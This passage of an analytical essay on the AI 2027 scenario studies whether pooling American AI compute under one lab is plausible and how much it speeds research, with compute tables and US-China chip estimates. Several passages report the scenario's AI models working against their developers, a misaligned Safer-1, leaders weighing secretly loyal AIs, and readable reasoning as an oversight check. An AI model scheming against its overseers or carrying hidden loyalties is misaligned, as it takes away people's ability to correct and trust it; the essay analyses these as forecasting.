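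A larger American lead over China might leave more room to be careful, or it might alarm China into going faster. In AI 2027, the pooled compute alarms China, but China first seeks a mutual slowdown, with war as the alternative. Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because of the concentration of power.

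Some of the advantages are larger in the story than they would usually be. OpenBrain multiplies its compute by 2.5. AIs also do nearly all of its research, so human bureaucracy should slow it down less than it would an ordinary laboratory. Closing five projects also leaves five fewer that could build a dangerous model. This matters more than usual because OpenBrain has just discovered that the standard way of training such models produced one that was working against it.

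The security advantage is more doubtful. OpenBrain takes in much of the other companies' staff, so the number of people who could leak its secrets may not fall much, and each of them could now reveal more. The government might also be able to protect a few separate projects to a high standard without merging them.

The merger also removes the only American companies with enough expertise to check OpenBrain's claims. Their leaders keep some influence as members of the committee, where their doubts about OpenBrain's safety record may do more good than they did from outside, so the deal spreads control over OpenBrain's AIs among more people. But it leaves nobody outside the committee with an American AI of similar strength. The committee could still use its AIs against the public, because the rule about reading one another's logs only protects members from each other.

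In AI 2027, some of the new leaders think about taking over the world, perhaps by training the AIs to be secretly loyal to them. They hold back partly because their allies or the AIs might betray them. Readable reasoning also helps guard against this, since the technique that exposes an AI's plots would expose a secret loyalty too. This protection weakens in February with Safer-3, whose reasoning people can't read directly. By then the compute is still pooled, and the separate companies no longer have AGI projects to go back to.

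A careful version of the deal would therefore include a date or condition for returning the compute, and outside access to the safety evidence. Leasing the compute would make the return provision fairly easy. Neither provision appears in the story, and the companies' leaders have little reason to ask for either once they have seats on the committee.

The AI Futures Project now recommends a very different arrangement, a verified slowdown agreed between the US and China in which multiple companies in multiple countries develop AI slowly and safely, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment and on spreading the technology's power widely, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Such an agreement would make pooling largely unnecessary, because a slower American company would no longer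 need its competitors' chips to keep up with a Chinese one.

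## How much of the pooled compute could be used

Even after the other companies agree, OpenBrain ends up with only 50% of the world's AI compute, out of the 70% located in the US. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project gives its reasons for leaving out the other 20%: some of these chips sit in many small clusters, some run applications that can't be interrupted, and others would be too difficult to bring together and protect properly. OpenBrain began with 20%, so it receives 30 of the 50 percentage points held by others in the US. The deal comes in November, and by December OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute, which leaves a few weeks to gather and secure the additional compute.

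The 50% figure is believable for late 2027 if OpenBrain also takes over the chips that serve the other companies' customers. A few weeks is probably too short, mainly because of security.

### Who uses American compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, estimates how much compute each leading lab uses. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced labs together probably used less than half. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gave a figure for each lab at the same date. The shares in the table assume Epoch's reference figure of 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million, but some were not yet running.

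| Lab, December 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of operating world compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% |

These are median estimates with wide ranges (DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million). If the government had pooled all five labs' compute under OpenAI at that point, OpenAI would have had 3.5 times as much as before. That is more than OpenBrain's 2.5-fold increase, but the merged project would still have had well under half of the world's compute.

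The real distribution of compute is moving toward the one in the story. As an illustration, Epoch supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. If that continued for two years and the other three labs kept their shares, OpenAI would have about 19% of world compute at the end of 2027 and all five labs about 53%. OpenBrain has 20% before the deal and 50% after it, so AI 2027's figures look realistic, although assuming two years of constant growth rates is generous. The story may be less realistic in having one clear leader. Epoch cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 gigawatts of datacenter capacity by the end of 2026, so the largest "trailing" company could have as much capacity as the one that receives its chips.

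However, not all of a lab's compute is available for research. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half to serve users. If the trailing labs kept half of their chips to serve customers, the merged project in the 2027 extrapolation would have about 36% of world compute instead of 53%, and OpenAI's gain would be a little under twofold. OpenBrain could close the other companies' services, since its own public model is much better, but many of their customers would then switch to OpenBrain, which would need compute to serve them.

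Google and Meta also use a lot of chips outside their AI labs. Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027, Google, Meta and xAI will use over 30% of the world's compute for AGI development, enough for the whole transfer even without Anthropic. But he assumes that Google and Meta will by then devote 90% and 80% of their chips to this work, up from about 30% in 2024. Epoch's best guess is that DeepMind had slightly under half of Google's compute at the end of 2025. If that were still true in 2027, Google would contribute 9% of world compute instead of 16%.

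The rest of Google's chips mostly serve cloud customers or run the systems that select which ads and videos people see. The government could shut down the ad systems without endangering anyone, but ads bring in much of the money that pays for the datacenters. Cloud customers would be harder to cut off, because some of them presumably run the critical applications that the AI Futures Project leaves out of the pool.

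Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, which is close to the story's 70% for the whole country. Smaller American owners would add to the 71%, but some of the chips are in other countries. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all of the compute OpenAI and Anthropic use. For a company like Anthropic, pooling would largely mean changing the tenant in datacenters it doesn't own, and the machines and the people who run them could stay where they are.

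### Which work needs one large site

Distance matters most for large training runs, because all the chips work on one model and must keep exchanging results, so a slow connection slows the whole run. OpenBrain has spent billions on fiber cables that let its campuses work almost as if they were at one site. The trailing companies' datacenters are not on that network, and nobody could lay comparable cables in a few weeks. Dean doubted that OpenAI could join its different providers' datacenters for one large run in 2024, but expected that better algorithms might later allow the largest runs to be spread over two or three sites.

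By late 2027 OpenBrain has little work of this kind. The shares in the table come from Dean's budget for the last quarter of 2027, which assumes that OpenBrain is racing but is the most detailed budget available. The last column is a judgment based on how each kind of work runs.

| Use of OpenBrain's compute, late 2027 | Share | Needs one tightly linked site? |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 20% | The largest do |
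| Generating synthetic training data | 22% | No |
| Research experiments | 35% | Only the largest |
| Running AI researchers | 6% | No |
| Serving customers | 13% | No |
| Monitoring the AIs | 4% | No |

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training other models. Thousands of copies of the model can write it separately, and the finished text is easy to send elsewhere. The AI researchers are also copies of a model, and even in Dean's fastest arrangement each instance uses only ten of OpenBrain's specialized chips. Most experiments are small, and OpenBrain runs huge numbers of them every day, so it can give each site its own batch.

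Even the 20% for training runs overstates how much compute must be in one place. Only a twentieth of that share, or about 1% of OpenBrain's compute, goes to pretraining. The rest goes to further training of existing models, and much of that involves copies attempting tasks, which they can do at separate sites. Safer-1 reuses Agent-2's pretraining, so the slowdown does not require a giant new pretraining run. If OpenBrain did want one, it could use its own connected campuses and move its other work to the new sites.

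Dean expects training compute to stay roughly constant in late 2027 while new chips go to experiments and running AI researchers, which are the easiest work to spread across distant sites. Distance is therefore the least serious technical obstacle to pooling.

China's AI companies divide their work in a similar way in the story. One campus might do pretraining while others generate data or run experiments. But the Chinese companies start in mid-2026 by sharing only ideas, because they are busy finishing earlier work, and they take until the end of the year to share model weights and split up tasks. The American companies do all of this in weeks. OpenBrain has far better AIs to help with the engineering than China had in 2026, so its merger should be faster, though probably not this fast.

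### Moving onto another company's chips

The trailing companies do not all use the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and that about four fifths of Google's share is in its own TPU chips. Amazon has its own Trainium chips, while the other large American owners mostly have Nvidia's. Software tuned for one kind of chip may run badly on another, or not at all.

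H100-equivalents don't show this difference. Epoch AI calculates them from the maximum number of simple 8-bit operations a chip can perform, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s whoever is using it. Epoch cautions that chips differ in their strengths and weaknesses. OpenBrain's extra 30% of world compute might therefore be somewhat less useful to it at first than to the companies that gave it up.

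One lab can use all three kinds of chip, as Anthropic does. By April 2026 Anthropic was using over a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude, alongside TPUs and Nvidia chips. This took years of engineering, with Anthropic and Amazon working closely together since 2023. OpenBrain should need much less time because its AIs have been better than the best human coders since March 2027. Many of the trailing companies' engineers also join it, presumably bringing software that already works on those companies' chips. OpenBrain could also keep some kinds of work on one type of chip so that it doesn't have to adapt everything.

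Letting AIs do this quickly creates a safety problem. Safer-1 is misaligned, and it or an older model would write much of the software for datacenters with nearly a third of the world's compute. People can read Safer-1's reasoning, but they would still have to check a very large amount of new code in a hurry.

The closest real case to pooling took one to two months. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a datacenter built by its competitor xAI, and get access to over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, wrote in a filing quoted by Willison (2026) that capacity would increase through May and June. xAI continued to run its own AI on its other large site, Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), but the filing also gives Anthropic some of that site's capacity.

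Several things made that deal easier than the one in AI 2027. The chips were Nvidia's, which Anthropic already used elsewhere. TechInformed reported that the capacity was meant to improve service for Claude subscribers, so Anthropic did not have to coordinate the site closely with its others. SpaceX was also a willing seller. Anthropic agreed to pay it nearly $45 billion over three years for capacity at the two sites, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

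The story's transfer is also over 80 times as large. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and OpenBrain receives about 25 million. Different teams can hand over different sites at the same time, so the size difference matters less than it might seem. xAI plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and 18 sites of that size would be enough for the whole transfer.

Anthropic's other big deals of 2026 have longer schedules. Its April agreement with Amazon was to provide nearly a gigawatt by the end of the year, about eight months later. Another April agreement, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, covers about 3.5 gigawatts but only starts in 2027 (Quartz, 2026). These deals are slow because much of the capacity still had to be built or installed, so they are a poor guide to how long it takes to switch a running datacenter to a new user.

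They are better guides to what would happen if OpenBrain tried to move chips from small clusters to a secure site. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, and weeks by the end of that year. OpenBrain would also need spare buildings and power, and would have to pack and ship the chips before installing them. The AI Futures Project is right to leave small clusters out of a transfer that has to finish by December.

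Existing contracts could cause a longer delay than the hardware. SpaceX and Anthropic can each end their agreement, but only with 90 days' notice. If a cloud company gave its customers that much notice in mid-November 2027, the chips they use would not be free until mid-February, well after DeepCent has caught up. A government order under the Defense Production Act could free the chips sooner, but it would cut off the customers with little warning.

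### Keeping the new sites secure

AI 2027 measures security on a scale from RAND, a research organization. At level 2 a company can stop only low-priority attacks by capable hackers, and at level 3 it can resist top criminal groups and its own disloyal employees. Defense against states requires levels 4 and 5. OpenBrain is at level 2 in early 2026, and the government is not satisfied with the protection of its model weights until about May 2027. Some of the trailing companies have adopted similar measures by then, but AI 2027 does not give their level. If these companies are far behind, OpenBrain has to secure their sites in a few weeks, although securing its own took over a year.

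This time OpenBrain knows what to build, and its AIs are excellent at cybersecurity, so they can find and fix weak software very quickly. They cannot speed up background checks on datacenter staff or the rebuilding of a site's physical defenses as much. OpenBrain and the government also agreed in August to have an emergency shutdown system for datacenters where anything suspicious happens, and the new sites would need one too.

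In the meantime, OpenBrain could move its public services to less secure sites, because the public model is weaker than its best one. This would free its secure chips for research. But serving customers takes only 13% of OpenBrain's original compute, or 2.6% of the world's, so it would fill less than a tenth of the new capacity. Most of the other work would put valuable weights or research secrets on the new sites, since even a small experiment can reveal an idea that DeepCent has not had.

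Safer-1 is probably no better at research than DeepCent's own AI at first, so stealing its weights in November would not speed DeepCent up much. Safer-2's weights would be more valuable to steal, and Safer-3's much more so. OpenBrain could therefore take some risk with Safer-1's weights on the new sites, provided it had secured them by January. Research secrets would still be exposed, so it would have to keep its most important experiments at its existing sites.

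DeepCent is even more cautious and leaves out all chips at sites without hardened security. If OpenBrain did the same, it would have to secure each site before using its chips, so the pooled compute would become available gradually.

A reasonable guess is that OpenBrain could use half of the new compute by late December and nearly all of it by February or March. In December it would then have 35% of world compute, 1.75 times its share before the deal and 3.5 times DeepCent's. During the month when the two companies are level, its advantage would still be large, but much smaller than the fivefold one in the story. The guess relies heavily on the Colossus 1 deal, and there is no comparable case of a company quickly protecting so many datacenters against a state.

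### A larger share for alignment

OpenBrain can increase its alignment research much more by reallocating its compute than by pooling. Dean's budget gives alignment 3% of the compute for internal work, down from 5% in 2024. Internal work (synthetic data, experiments and running AI researchers) uses 63% of OpenBrain's compute, so alignment gets 1.9% of the total. Dean notes that the share "spikes" in the slowdown ending but gives no new figure.

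If OpenBrain raised alignment's share to 30%, alignment would get ten times as much compute without any new chips. The table compares this with pooling, starting from Dean's average of 15 million H100-equivalents for OpenBrain in late 2027. Capabilities research here means all internal work other than alignment.

| Alignment's share of internal work | Pooling? | H100-equivalents for alignment | Alignment compute | Capabilities compute |
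|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | No | 0.28 million | 1x | 1x |
| 3% | Yes | 0.71 million | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| 30% | No | 2.8 million | 10x | 0.72x |
| 30% | Yes | 7.1 million | 25x | 1.8x |

The Oversight Committee could make the tenfold increase in alignment compute on the day it votes to slow down, without anyone else's consent. Capabilities research would lose 28% of its compute, a modest loss for a company that has just given up Agent-4, though it comes at a bad time. With pooling as well, OpenBrain would have 25 times as much compute as before for alignment and 1.8 times as much for capabilities.

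However, ten times the compute would not produce ten times the progress, and alignment may be especially short of people. Even with the outside experts, OpenBrain has only a few dozen experienced alignment researchers until hundreds more join in December. The AIs can run far more experiments than these researchers can check, and OpenBrain is slowing down because it can't let the AIs check themselves.

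The 3% also leaves out some of the most important work in the slowdown. Much of the trial and error behind Safer-2 would presumably fall under training runs in Dean's budget, which are separate from internal work. A committee that wanted to protect alignment research would also have to reserve part of the training budget for it.

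## How extra compute becomes research speed

With 2.5 times as much compute, OpenBrain's research would go 2.5 times as fast only if compute were the only thing limiting it. AI 2027 comes close to assuming that compute is the only limit. By late 2027, AIs can think of new ideas and write the code to test them very quickly, but the tests still have to run on chips. On the most plausible numbers, pooling makes OpenBrain's research about 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which still leaves Safer-1 at roughly half Agent-4's speed.

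### Why experiments hold research back

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) describe a typical month at an AI company. Most of the compute goes to one large training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week and uses even smaller ones in between to find bugs. Teams test ideas that work at a small scale again at a larger one, and the best end up in the main training run. While one team writes code or studies its results, the chips run another team's experiments, so they are rarely idle.

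An AI that codes as well as the best human engineers, but much faster, might speed up the coding in this cycle about 100-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that research overall would go only five times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Most of the gain comes from using the same chips more efficiently. The AIs can catch bugs before a run starts, stop a run once the answer is clear, and design smaller experiments. The company can also give all its chips to its most important project for a while, because the chips no longer sit idle while that team codes.

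Running the AIs takes about a sixth as much compute as the experiments in Dean's budget. OpenBrain could double the number of AI researchers with little extra compute, but they would have to test their ideas on the same chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander describes how skeptics use this point. They argue that better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, but that researchers need chips to run the experiments that show which algorithms work.

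### From 1,000 times the talent to 25 times the speed

The AI Futures Project agrees that the bottleneck is severe. *Why America Wins* describes an extreme case in which AIs multiply a company's research talent by 1,000, and each AI is as productive as the best human researchers. In that case, progress is only 25 times as fast.

This estimate comes from the takeoff forecast, in which Kokotajlo and Lifland start from the human staff and add the AIs' advantages one at a time. The company has 30 times as many AI researchers as it had human ones, and each works 30 times as fast. Multiplying the two gives 900, or roughly 1,000.

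| Change | Effect on research speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7x | Poll on working with less compute, adjusted |
| 30 times as many researchers | 3x | Judgment |
| Everyone is as good as the best | 2.5x | Survey of eight current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, adjusted |
| The AIs share the same blind spots | about 0.5x | Guess |
| All together | 26x | |

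The first step matters most for pooling. People who think 30 times as fast have only a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of their compute would leave them working at 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because frontier research needs more compute. Extending it to a thirtieth of the compute gave them 22%, and 22% of 30 is about 7. (The formula they print actually gives 26%, which would raise the total from 26x to about 29x. This hardly matters when their 90% range is 8x to 139x.)

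Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried two other methods. The first used an earlier survey that had asked five current or former employees of frontier AI companies what would happen if everyone had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. After adjustments, their answers gave 24x. The second multiplied separate estimates for each way the AIs could help and gave 417x, which they rejected as too high. The agreement between 24x and 26x is only limited reassurance, since both numbers depend on a few people's guesses and include the same 2.5x for talent.

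Agent-4 gets well beyond 25x because of its research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The staff Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed thought a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if everyone there had the best researchers' taste instead of the median researcher's. Agent-4's 70x is 2.8 times 25x, so by this measure Agent-4 is almost as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median at a leading company.

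### What pooling does to research speed

In a simple model, research speed is proportional to compute raised to a power α, the compute exponent. Multiplying compute by k then multiplies speed by k^α. To double its speed, OpenBrain needs twice the compute if α = 1 and four times the compute if α = 0.5.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a similar equation, in which algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute raised to a power and on how hard new ideas have become to find. The equation leaves out research labor, on the assumption that compute is the main bottleneck.

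For pooling, k = 2.5. Safer-1's 20x becomes equivalent to 50x if α = 1 (20 × 2.5) and about 32x if α = 0.5 (20 × √2.5). Neither is close to 70x. To cancel the whole 3.5-fold penalty, OpenBrain would need 3.5 times its original compute if α = 1, and about 12 times (3.5²) if α = 0.5.

| α | Safer-1's 20x after pooling | Compute needed to match Agent-4's 70x | OpenBrain's speed relative to DeepCent's with equal AIs, before and after pooling |
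|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26x | 65 times | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 29x | 23 times | 1.3 → 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 32x | 12 times | 1.4 → 2.2 |
| 0.65 | 36x | 7 times | 1.6 → 2.8 |
| 1 | 50x | 3.5 times | 2 → 5 |

OpenBrain starts with a fifth of the world's compute, so without new chips its compute can grow at most fivefold. Even a fivefold increase would cancel the penalty only if α were at least 0.78. If α = 1, OpenBrain would need 3.5 times its original compute, which is 70% of the world's total and every AI chip in America. If it can use only half of the new compute by late December, the gain is smaller at first, and Safer-1 would reach the equivalent of 26x with α = 0.5, or 35x with α = 1.

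Pooling therefore shortens the recovery but can't cancel the penalty at once. In the story, OpenBrain takes about three months to return to Agent-4's level, and it has the pooled compute for roughly the last two. Without it, the work of those two months would have taken a little over three months with α = 0.5 and five with α = 1, so the whole recovery would have taken four to six months. These estimates hold even though research accelerates along the way, because extra compute multiplies research speed at every level of capability.

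Pooling also raises the compute ratio, OpenBrain's compute divided by DeepCent's, from 2 to 5. With α = 0.5, OpenBrain does research 2.2 times as fast as DeepCent once their AIs are equally good, up from 1.4 times before pooling. OpenBrain can therefore lose its lead and still regain it, although its chances also depend on how large the lead was.

### Estimates of the compute exponent

The AI 2027 materials imply very different values of α. If a tenth of the compute leaves researchers at 40% of their speed, α is 0.4. Polls about having more compute imply a lower α. In an informal Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that ten times the compute would make research 1.2 to 2 times as fast, which puts α between 0.08 and 0.3. But in a passage on verifying a treaty, the AI Futures Project assumes that a secret cluster with 5% of the previous compute could do research roughly 5%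 as fast, which implies that α is 1. If α were 0.4, the cluster could do research 30% as fast.

Much of the difference probably comes from whether people or AIs are doing the research. People who suddenly get ten times as many chips can't design and code ten times as many experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that giving one team all of a company's compute instead of a fifth would make the team about 1.5 times as fast today, but about five times as fast once AIs do the coding. The first guess implies an α of 0.25 and the second an α of 1.

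In an automated company, chips also supply the labor, so OpenBrain could use its new compute to run 2.5 times as many AI researchers as well as 2.5 times as many experiments. No poll of human researchers accounts for that added labor. Even so, α is probably below 1, because the additional AIs would duplicate some of each other's work and some experiments can't begin until others have finished.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model includes diminishing returns of this kind. By default, it raises experiment compute to the power 0.65 and coding labor to the power 0.5, then combines them as slight complements, so more of one makes the other somewhat more valuable. If AIs do all the coding and both inputs grow in proportion to a company's compute, experiment output grows as compute raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.65. Pooling would then raise Safer-1 to the equivalent of 32x to 36x.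 These exponents are also judgments, but they fit OpenBrain's situation better than the polls do and are the best basis for an estimate.

OpenAI's spending suggests a higher number. According to the AI Futures Project, the company spends six times as much on compute as on labor. In the simplest economic model, a company that divides its research budget efficiently spends a share α of it on compute, so α would be 6/7, or about 0.86. But much of OpenAI's compute serves customers or trains the models it sells, so the share for research alone would be lower.

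### Whether better researchers can replace compute

For the capability penalty, the question is different: how much can a company gain from better researchers when its compute stays the same? Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using the history of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. During those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and labor can easily replace each other, companies should have used far more compute per researcher as a result.

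Whitfill and Wu measured this response with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, either input can largely replace the other. If it is 0, extra labor is useless without extra compute.

Their first estimate was 2.58, which suggests that labor can replace compute fairly easily. They then measured compute by how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company could afford. Frontier models were growing so quickly that these experiments became more expensive relative to staff, even though chips became cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. By this measure, even a huge increase in research labor would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

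The data are too weak to show which estimate is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

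There is also no good historical test of adding much more labor while hardware stays fixed. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that over the last decade the compute used for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, while algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. They consider it unknown at what point bottlenecks will slow automated AI research.

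The second estimate would be better for OpenBrain, because if progress depends mainly on large experiments, Agent-4's extra intelligence matters less and the pooled chips matter more. But OpenBrain would have to keep its training runs the same size. If it made them 2.5 times as large, each frontier-sized experiment would need 2.5 times as much compute, and OpenBrain could run no more of them than before. Reusing Agent-2's pretraining for Safer-1 helps avoid this.

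In 2026, researchers were still divided on how much limited compute would slow AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, because it is unclear whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. If they do, the limited data suggest that AI research can't keep accelerating through better software alone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiment compute out of its model but acknowledges that it could be a strong complement to labor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, running AIs and training separately, because a shortage of any of them could slow progress.

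Much of this debate concerns r, the number of times the value of AI labor doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r stays above 1, research keeps accelerating on the same hardware. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate implies an r of about 4. They report that Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, had lowered his estimate from 2 to 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI think r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for experiment compute and data. They think better software would yield less than a tenfold gain in efficiency before the acceleration ended. If so, progress on both sides would soon depend mainly on chips, and OpenBrain's pooled compute would be more valuable than the story suggests.

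Others expect better judgment to make compute much more useful. One commenter on the LessWrong post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* guesses that much better taste and flawless coding could make the same compute over 100 times as useful. (Amdahl's law says that the parts of a process you can't speed up limit the speed of the whole.) Kokotajlo and Lifland answer this objection similarly, arguing that an AI that picks experiments twice as valuable will make progress twice as fast, even if each experiment takes as long as before.

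Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* shows how much the largest speedup claims require. A 2,500-fold speedup could come from choosing experiments 10 times as well, learning 5 times as much from each, avoiding bugs that would have ruined half of them, and using a twenty-fifth of the compute per experiment, any one of which would be remarkable. But Agent-4 is only 3.5 times as fast as Safer-1. It could get that advantage by choosing experiments twice as well and learning 1.75 times as much from each, which seems realistic for an AI with somewhat superhuman taste. Safer-1's 3.5-fold penalty is therefore believable even if compute is a serious bottleneck.

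### How the multipliers treat compute

In February 2028, OpenBrain's Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200, a third higher than DeepCent-1's 150. Each multiplier is relative to the company's own speed without AI, so the comparison may leave out the effect of OpenBrain's extra chips.

In an appendix, Kokotajlo and Lifland define every company's multiplier as if the company had OpenBrain's staff and compute, with both growing along past trends. Otherwise, a company could raise its multiplier by buying chips or dismissing staff, without changing its AI. Under this definition, Safer-1's multiplier stays at 20x after pooling, even though OpenBrain's research gets faster, so the 32x and 50x above are equivalents.

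If the story's figures follow the appendix, OpenBrain's real speed advantage over DeepCent in February is 200/150 × 5^α, which is about 3 times with α = 0.5 and 6.7 times with α = 1.

The August 2027 multipliers, however, seem to include the effect of compute already. DeepCent has a multiplier of 10 and half as much compute as OpenBrain, whose multiplier is 25. The multipliers alone would put DeepCent at 40% of OpenBrain's speed, which roughly fits the story's "half the pace". Adding the effect of compute would reduce this to 28% with α = 0.5, or 20% with α = 1.

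The appendix's definition, which leaves out the effect of extra compute, makes more sense for the February figures. If they included that effect, DeepCent-1 would be reaching 150x with a fifth of the compute, so it would have to be a considerably better researcher than Safer-3. But in the story, America's capability advantage is growing again by then. The gap between 200x and 150x therefore probably understates how much faster OpenBrain is.

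### DeepSeek and the case for better algorithms

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known example of skill making up for a shortage of chips. Its R1 model performed very well for its price, and early reports put the training cost at only $6 million. The AI Futures Project cites an earlier model, DeepSeek v3, as a case where brilliant researchers compensated for having less compute.

If DeepCent could do the same, OpenBrain's extra chips would give it a much smaller advantage. A method that halves the compute needed for a task has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so about a year and a half of ordinary algorithmic progress would offset a fivefold advantage in compute. With a multiplier of 150, DeepCent-1 could make that much progress in under four days if it didn't run into hard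 limits. But OpenBrain's AIs are also improving their algorithms, so DeepCent gains on OpenBrain only from methods that OpenBrain lacks.

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project replies that DeepSeek's real costs were probably closer to $1.6 billion, and that it had bought many chips just before American export controls took effect. Western models from around the same time probably also performed better for their price. The $6 million could still be right for a single training run, but a good run depends on earlier experiments. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence that a company can do without compute.

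The group also argues that algorithmic secrets spread quickly, because companies read each other's papers, study each other's models and hire each other's staff. This reply was good in 2025 but is less convincing for the slowdown, when both projects are secret and heavily guarded. If DeepCent made a breakthrough in December 2027, OpenBrain might not learn of it for weeks.

The group's last argument may underestimate how much human talent could help China. It holds that even two to four times as much talent would hardly help, because 1,000 times the talent gives only 25 times the speed. But in the takeoff forecast, 30 times as many researchers triple the speed. If the same relationship holds for smaller numbers, two to four times as many would make research 1.25 to 1.6 times as fast. OpenBrain's original twofold advantage in compute makes research only 1.4 times as fast with α = 0.5. On the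 group's own numbers, then, Chinese talent could offset much or all of America's advantage before pooling, though not the 2.2-fold speedup that OpenBrain gets from a fivefold advantage in compute.

By December 2027, however, the quality of each company's AI matters much more than its human talent, and OpenBrain has given up its best model, Agent-4. To repeat DeepSeek's success, DeepCent would need a model with much better research taste than Safer-1, and it is free to train one whose reasoning nobody can read. With α = 0.5, DeepCent would overcome the fivefold difference in compute if its AI were more than 2.2 times as good at research as OpenBrain's, which is a smaller gap than the one between Agent-4 and Safer-1, where Agent-4 was 3.5 times as good.

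## The compute and capability gap between the US and China in 2026

OpenBrain's fivefold advantage after pooling depends on China having about 10% of the world's AI compute and giving all of it to DeepCent. China had nearly 10% at the end of 2025, but its share has probably fallen since, and dozens of companies split it. The best Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones, about as far behind as DeepCent is in mid-2026 in the story.

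### China's share of world compute

AI 2027 gives China about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 and 10% in August 2027. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the US had 75% of advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expected these shares to hold through 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 machines, supports that split. The AI Futures Project also assumed that China would put two thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world total, into one project.

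Newer estimates of the American advantage differ widely, mostly because they count different things. The largest compare a single year's production. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia to make 23 million. This comparison helps show where the totals are heading, but it leaves out the chips China already had and those it imports.

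Epoch AI also estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding them brings China's total to about 1.9 million, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

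Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, largely in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they rent about a million H100-equivalents, more than they get from any other source. This brings ChinaTalk's total to 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | What it counts | China's part | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | All advanced AI chips, 2024 | 15% of the world total | 5x |
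| ChinaTalk | Chips in China plus chips rented abroad | 14% | 6x at most |
| Epoch AI | Chips that reached each country since 2022 | 10% | 7x |
| Epoch AI | Chips owned at the end of 2025, without smuggling | just over 5% | 14x |
| Epoch AI | Huawei's and Nvidia's production in 2026 | 4% of Nvidia's | 26x |

China's share of world compute also depends on the unit used. The compute forecast for *Europe 2031*, a later scenario by other authors, puts China at 11.5% by electrical power but only about 5% by performance, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Even H100-equivalents probably overstate Huawei's output, since its software is much less mature than Nvidia's and leaves more of each chip's capacity idle.

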